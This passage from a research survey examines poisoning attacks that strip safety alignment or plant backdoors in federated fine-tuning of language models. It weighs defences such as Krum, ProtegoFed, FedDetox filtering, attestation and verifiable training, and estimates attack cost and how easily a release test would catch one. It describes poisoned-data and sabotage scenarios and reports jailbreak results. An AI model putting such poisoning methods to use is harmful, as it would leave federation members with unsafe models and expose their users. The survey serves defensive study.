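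Averaging doesn't remove a weak push that all the updates share, as an invented example shows. Suppose each of ten updates has a component of 0.2 in the backdoor direction, 1 in a direction that serves the common task, and 2 in a direction specific to that client. In one update, the ratio of the squared backdoor component to the sum of the other two squared is $0.2^2/(1^2+2^2) = 0.008$. Averaging leaves the two shared components unchanged, but the client-specific components partly cancel and shrink to $2/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.63$. The ratio rises to $0.04/(1+0.4) \approx 0.029$, more than three times as high. The global model moves in the backdoor direction every round, even though each update looks almost clean.

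The measured ratio rose quickly during training, peaked and then slowly declined. Once the model has learned the backdoor, poisoned examples produce little loss, so affected clients send updates much like those from other clients. A server that inspects only late rounds could therefore miss the poison.

The peak was highest when half the clients were affected and fell above that share. The researchers attribute the drop to the measurement, because an average over the few remaining clean clients is unreliable. If all clients are affected, as in the main experiments, the ratio can't be calculated because there is no clean average. A server also couldn't use the ratio as a detector, since calculating it requires knowing which clients are affected.

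### Defences that need a clean majority

Zhao, Hu and Liu tested Krum, which favours updates close to their neighbours, and FreqFed, which uses the frequency components of updates to look for poisoned ones. When fewer than half the clients were affected, both defences kept the attack success rate near zero and lowered ordinary accuracy by only one or two percentage points on average. Both failed once most clients were affected. A third defence, FoundationFL, which adds synthetic updates before applying a robust rule, was weak even when fewer than half the clients were affected.

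Krum did better here than it usually did against safety attacks. All clients had similar data from one task, which is close to what Krum's guarantee requires.

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026) confirmed the failure in *ProtegoFed* with 25 clients, each with 10% of its data poisoned. On one question-answering dataset with a rare-token trigger, the attack success rate was 98.1% without a defence, 96.8% with Krum, 97.3% with the median and 98.2% with FreqFed. There were exceptions, such as another dataset where the trigger was a biblical writing style and the median reduced the rate from 99.3% to 9.1%.

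Their own defence removes poisoned examples before training starts:

1. Each client computes a gradient for each of its examples and converts it into frequency components.
2. It groups the examples by these components and sends the server the centre of the largest group.
3. The server groups the centres from all clients, averages the main group and sends the result back.
4. Each client groups its examples again with this shared centre included, and trains only on the group that contains it.

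In 16 tests, this method found 92% to 100% of the poisoned examples and reduced the attack success rate to zero. The shared centre matters because a single client may have too few examples, or too much poison, to tell which group is clean. In one test, ten clients each ran an earlier detector alone. It found only 49% of the poisoned examples, and the attack still succeeded 86% of the time.

The method may not work as well on unaligned data. It relies on the model learning one fixed output faster than it learns varied answers. Every attack in these tests used the same planted sentence, but harmful answers vary from request to request, much as ordinary answers do.

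### Filtering harmful requests on the device

*FedDetox* deals with harmful requests directly. Its clients are small devices that can't run a large safety classifier such as Llama Guard 3-8B, so the server first trains MobileBERT (25 million parameters) to imitate Llama Guard. The training set has more than 14,000 examples, 40% of them malicious. MobileBERT learns from both the correct labels and the probabilities that Llama Guard assigns, so the labels correct Llama Guard's mistakes when it misses unsafe examples.

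Each client runs this filter on its own data, which never leaves the device. The clients then use direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of training in which each request $x$ comes with a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$. The loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

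where $\pi_\theta$ gives the probabilities of the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ those of a frozen reference model, and $\beta$ controls how far the two may differ. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the preferred answer over the rejected one more than the reference model does.

If the filter flags a request as unsafe, the client makes a standard refusal the preferred answer and the original harmful answer the rejected one, so the poisoned example trains the model to refuse.

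The experiments used Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and ten clients, with two selected in each of 100 rounds. About 40% of the 16,000 prompts were harmful, a far larger share than in the backdoor experiments. Some of the poisoned data came from HH-RLHF, with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The first four rows of the table show rates of harmful compliance, where lower is better. Higher is better in the other rows.

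| Test | Before training | Clean data only | Poisoned, no filter | Poisoned, FedDetox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 10.8% | – | 30.8% | 14.0% |
| DAN, fixed role-play jailbreaks | 83.6% | – | 78.5% | 74.8% |
| TAP, jailbreaks refined by repeated attempts | 67.0% | – | 77.0% | 61.0% |
| XSTest, unsafe requests answered | 24.0% | – | 44.0% | 25.0% |
| XSTest, safe requests answered | 92.8% | – | 97.2% | 94.4% |
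| TruthfulQA | 46.9% | 45.8% | 33.9% | 38.9% |
| MMLU, general knowledge | 59.6% | 60.0% | 57.9% | 59.1% |
| GSM8K, school mathematics | 60.7% | 56.8% | 53.5% | 55.4% |

The filter restored most of the lost safety on AdvBench and XSTest without making the model refuse more of the safe requests that merely sound dangerous. But the model was still easy to jailbreak, as it had been before training. The paper's claim that the method preserves general utility fits the MMLU and GSM8K scores but not TruthfulQA, where the model recovered less than half of the points it had lost to poisoning. Swapped preferences may teach a model to prefer worse answers in general, including to requests that contain nothing for the filter to flag.

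The results were clearer for the pretrained version of the model, which had little safety to preserve. Its attack success rate on AdvBench was 62.8% before training, 58.7% after training on poisoned data and 15.8% with FedDetox.

Replacing the harmful answers with refusals worked better than removing them. When clients only discarded flagged examples, the Instruct model's attack success rate on AdvBench was 25.6%, not far below the 30.8% with no filter. The paper attributes this to the fact that discarding examples doesn't teach the model what to refuse. The filter may also miss some harmful examples, in which case the new refusals would offset the remaining poison. The paper doesn't report the filter's detection rate, which would help to distinguish between these explanations.

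The filter checks only the request, so it would probably miss a trivia question whose answer contains a planted link. It would also miss examples that look harmless but weaken refusals. *DataShield* (2026) targets these examples by measuring how far each one shifts the model in a direction associated with compliance and removing those with the largest shifts.

### Can the server make every client use the filter?

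A filter on a client's own device helps a client that wants clean data, but a malicious client can switch it off, train on unaligned data and send the update as usual. The server has no access to the data or the filter's decisions.

Special hardware could let the server check what a client ran. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that other software on the device can't alter. The environment records which training steps the program took and how it used the data, then sends the server a signed report. The server rejects the update if the report doesn't match the expected program. If the filter were part of that program, the server could detect when a client skipped it.

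This system, Sentinel, is designed for attacks by an outsider who has broken into a client's software. It does not directly defend against someone with physical access to the machine, which a malicious company in a federation would have because it owns its machines. The researchers tested Sentinel on Raspberry Pi computers, which are far too small to train a language model with seven billion parameters.

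Such a check also reveals little about where the data came from. *Poisoning Prevention in Federated Learning and Differential Privacy* (Rattanavipanon and De Oliveira Nunes, 2024) solves this problem for small devices by having the hardware certify that the training data consists of the device's own sensor readings. Text has no comparable source. Hardware could certify that someone typed an answer on a particular machine, but the answer could still be harmful.

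Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method that lets a client convince the server that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. *VeriLoRA* (2025) uses these proofs to show that a client carried out LoRA training correctly while keeping the training examples secret. This would stop model poisoning, but a safety attacker already trains correctly and could give a valid proof for an update based entirely on harmful answers.

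The proof would also have to cover the content of the data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (Nijsse, Su and colleagues, 2026) does this for water treatment plants, whose sensor readings must obey physical laws. For example, the level in a tank has to match the flow in and out. Each plant proves that its data satisfies these laws before the server accepts its update. The guarantee fails if a plant submits genuine data for the check and trains on something else.

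To close that gap, the client must prove that it trained on the data it submitted. Nijsse and colleagues think proofs of full training require too much computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) reports that they are feasible when only LoRA matrices change, at 16.8 to 31.2 seconds of computation per training step. At that rate, a client that takes ten steps per round would need roughly three to five extra minutes per round.

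A federation could in principle combine these proofs, so that each client shows that every example passed a safety filter and that it trained on exactly those examples. None of these studies has built such a system for harmful text. Even then, an attacker could choose examples that the filter accepts, such as the harmless but damaging ones identified in *What is in Your Safe Data?*

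## How likely is such an attack in practice?

A deliberate attack on safety alignment is probably unlikely in the federations that train language models today. Their members are few and know each other, and anyone who only wants a model that answers harmful requests can make one alone. But a single malicious member of a small consortium would contribute as large a share of the updates as the attackers did in some of the experiments.

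### Who trains language models this way?

The clearest real deployment is at Sandia, Lawrence Livermore and Los Alamos, three US nuclear security laboratories. *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the laboratories first tested their system on Llama 3 models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, using recent scientific papers split evenly among the three sites. They then moved it to classified machines and trained models on proprietary data. In December 2025, *Three national security laboratories, one AI model* (Sandia Lab News) still called the project a prototype. Slides from Sandia National Laboratories (2026) also list a model with 30 billion parameters and report that Sandia's first internal dataset contained about 150 million tokens.

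The tests on scientific papers used continued pretraining, not instruction tuning. If the laboratories teach the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests only after the federated stage, an attack during that stage would have to survive the later safety training.

Kotevska and colleagues also describe federated instruction tuning of Llama-2 7B on chemistry tasks across four US Department of Energy supercomputers. One site trained on reaction chemistry, for example, and another on property prediction. Over eight rounds of plain averaging, the test loss fell from 1.39 to 0.37, and the global model did better than any site's own model. This was a demonstration on public data, but a real scientific consortium might well use a similar setup. The setup also resembles the mixed federation of medicine and mathematics in which every robust aggregation rule failed.

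Other examples are further from real use. *Towards the Next Frontier of LLMs, Training on Private Data* (2026) benchmarks federated tuning for sectors such as health care and finance, and *Flow of Knowledge* (2025) builds its federation from several existing medical datasets. AI4EOSC, a European research computing project, topped a public ranking of federated language models with a medical model, but ran the entire federation on one graphics card.

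Companies run federations for other kinds of model. NVIDIA lists two, both started in 2025, among the users of FLARE, its federated learning software. In one, AbbVie, Amgen, AstraZeneca, J&J and UCB jointly train models that predict the properties of biological drugs. In the other, biotech companies tune Eli Lilly's models on their own molecular data. Models like these don't answer requests, so they have no refusals for an attacker to remove.

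Federated learning also runs on phones. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) mentions Google's keyboard, Gboard, which predicts the next word, and Apple's Siri, which recognises speech. But none of the language-model projects above trains on anonymous users' devices.

### What would the attacker gain?

An attacker who wants an unsafe model only for their own use gains little by poisoning a federation. Qi and colleagues found that a few training steps on harmful pairs remove most of a chat model's refusals, outside any federation. A member of a federation can wait until training ends, keep a copy of the global model, which has also learned from the other members' data, and remove the refusals in private. Poisoning the shared model takes longer, risks discovery and doesn't give the attacker a better model.

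The added harm falls on the other members, who may deploy a model they believe is safe, and on anyone its users then hurt. An attacker therefore needs a reason to want other people's model to be unsafe, such as sabotage. Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that a company could benefit from making a competitor's service slightly worse. A bank that trained a model with its competitors could poison it, repair its own copy and leave the others with a chatbot that embarrasses them.

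An attacker might also want to misuse one particular system. For example, a company's assistant may be able to look up customer records, which a private copy of the model can't do. An unsafe shared model would then be more useful to the attacker than an unsafe private one.

An attack on safety alignment would be an odd way to sabotage a model used at the nuclear laboratories. The users are presumably vetted staff, and wrong technical answers would probably do more damage than a willingness to answer harmful requests.

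An outsider who breaks into a member's system could also carry out the attack. Shejwalkar and colleagues think outsiders are unlikely to poison a federation of banks or hospitals, because professionals maintain the software and an intruder would have to stay in the system for a long time. But their argument is about model poisoning, in which the intruder has to manipulate update after update. An attacker targeting safety alignment only has to change the training data once, before the first round. The member's own software then produces the poisoned updates, so a brief intrusion could be enough.

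An insider with permission to edit an organisation's data wouldn't have to break in. Contracts deter organisations from cheating each other, but here the organisation is also a victim. It can protect itself by reading its own data, which is realistic at the scale of the experiments. At one minute per example, one person could check 500 examples in just over eight hours, but a dataset of 150 million tokens would need an automatic filter.

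### One member in ten, or 100,000 phones

A single client's share of a federation depends entirely on how many clients there are:

| Federation | Clients | Share of one client |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear security laboratories | 3 | 33% |
| Chemistry demonstration | 4 | 25% |
| Main experiments of Ye and colleagues | 10 | 10% |
| Experiments of Li, Ngai and colleagues | 15 | 6.7% |
| Large consortium | 100 | 1% |
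| One million phones | 1,000,000 | 0.0001% |

In most of the federated safety experiments, between 10% and 50% of participants were malicious. One malicious participant in a consortium of ten makes up 10%, which was enough in one experiment to make the model much less safe. In the chemistry demonstration, which had four participants, one would make up 25%.

When the clients are phones, an attacker needs a large operation to reach the same shares. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could realistically poison the data of up to about 0.1% of devices, or manipulate the updates of up to about 0.01%. They base these limits on surveys of production systems and discussions among experts, so the limits are informed judgements rather than measurements. Earlier studies of attacks that lower a model's general accuracy had assumed shares of 20% to 50%.

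They also estimate that a device costs about $25. Buying a quarter of the devices for an app with a billion installations, such as Gboard, would mean buying 250 million devices for over $6 billion. Even in a federation of one million devices, buying 10% would mean buying 100,000 phones for $2.5 million, not counting the cost of running them undetected. Someone who controlled that many phones could make money more directly through bank fraud or stolen passwords. An insider at the app's developer might reach a large share of devices more cheaply, but would probably also control the server and so have no need to poison anything.

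If only 0.1% of clients are attackers, they have very little weight in training. With equal datasets, their expected total weight over 100 rounds equals a tenth of one round in which only attackers take part. In the main experiments of Ye and colleagues, the attackers' total weight equals 30 such rounds. At 0.1%, attackers would need 10,000 rounds to match the total weight of a lone attacker among ten clients over 100 rounds.

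This assumes that attackers can't claim unusually large datasets. Suppose one of the 50 clients in a round is an attacker with 100 times as many examples as each of the others. Under FedAvg, its update makes up 100/149, or about two thirds, of the average. Shejwalkar and colleagues recommend limiting the size of each client's dataset, and found that this works well against data poisoning.

Shejwalkar and colleagues report in their summary that, with 0.1% of clients poisoned and plain averaging, the accuracy of three classifiers fell by at most two percentage points, although their results section gives about five points for one of them. They conclude that production federations are highly robust. This is only partly reassuring about safety attacks, because the attackers they studied tried to spoil predictions on all inputs, and honest clients' correct labels counteracted the attack everywhere.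 Honest clients' data may counteract a safety attack much less. They also note that simple data poisoning can plant a backdoor despite advanced defences.

They also report that data poisoning has no effect on consortia, even with plain averaging. In that test, the attackers were individual customers whose data reached the members. Their example has 50 members with up to 50 customers each, so 50 malicious customers could take over at most one member, or 2% of the federation. They attribute the result to the very large number of honest members, which a consortium of ten doesn't have.

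It is unknown how much safety a model would lose if 0.1%, or even 1%, of clients were malicious. The smallest share tested by Ye and colleagues, by Li, Ngai and colleagues, and in *Safe-FedLLM* was one client in 15.

### How far do the experiments carry over?

In all three studies, the researchers simulated the clients and carried out the attacks themselves, so the results show what an attacker could do but not how often anyone tries. A real attack might also go unrecognised, since training without an attacker can produce an unsafe model too.

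Contracts, staff who check the data and vetting before members join would all make an attack harder, and the simulations included none of these. On the other hand, the simulated attackers did not try to adapt to a defence. Real training can also be long enough for an attack to work. The chemistry demonstration lasted eight rounds, and the attackers in the study by Li, Ngai and colleagues needed fewer than five, though with a high learning rate.

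The models in the federated experiments had at most about eight billion parameters, far fewer than the largest model at the nuclear laboratories. Size alone probably doesn't protect a model. Arditi and colleagues could switch off refusals in much larger chat models, and the backdoors of Souly, Rando and colleagues needed no more poisoned documents in large models than in small ones. But neither group used federated training. The federated experiments also trained small sets of added or existing parameters, whereas the nuclear laboratories' server combines copies of the whole model.

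The safety tests were narrow too. AdvBench and JailbreakBench both consist of single requests in English, so the results don't cover long conversations, other languages or models that use tools. Neither benchmark measures how much a harmful answer from a small model would help someone who could search the web instead.

### What would a release test catch?

The attacks in these experiments need no trigger, so testing the model on harmful requests would expose them. If a chat model answers 2% of these requests harmfully before training and 70% afterwards, 100 requests are more than enough to reveal the change. Any member who receives the model can repeat the test.

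A small loss of safety is harder to detect. On the 520 requests in AdvBench, a rise in the rate of harmful answers from 2% to 4% means about 21 such answers instead of 10. If the two results vary independently, the standard error of the difference is about 1.1 percentage points, so a rise of two points could be due to chance.

The usual checks on a federation could miss even a large loss of safety alignment. The chemistry demonstration tracked test loss on chemistry tasks, which wouldn't reveal whether the model still refused harmful requests. Kotevska and colleagues recommend a release-risk check before a site shares a model, its metrics or its outputs, but the danger they discuss is leakage of private data. They also recommend that reviewers sign the software that members run. A signature can show that the training program is genuine, but it doesn't cover the training data.

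If members receive the weights, they can remove the default system prompt, so the operator should also test the model without it. In the test by Arditi and colleagues, the prompt hid most of the loss of refusals.

The result is useful even if it doesn't identify the cause. A model that answers too many harmful requests needs more safety training, whether the cause was an attacker, contaminated data or tuning on harmless data that weakened its refusals.

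Passing the test doesn't rule out a hidden trigger or an attack limited to one subject. If only five of 520 requests concern that subject, answering all five harmfully lowers the model's safety rate by less than one percentage point. A federation in a sensitive field, such as chemistry, therefore needs a separate set of harmful requests from that field, large enough to score on its own.
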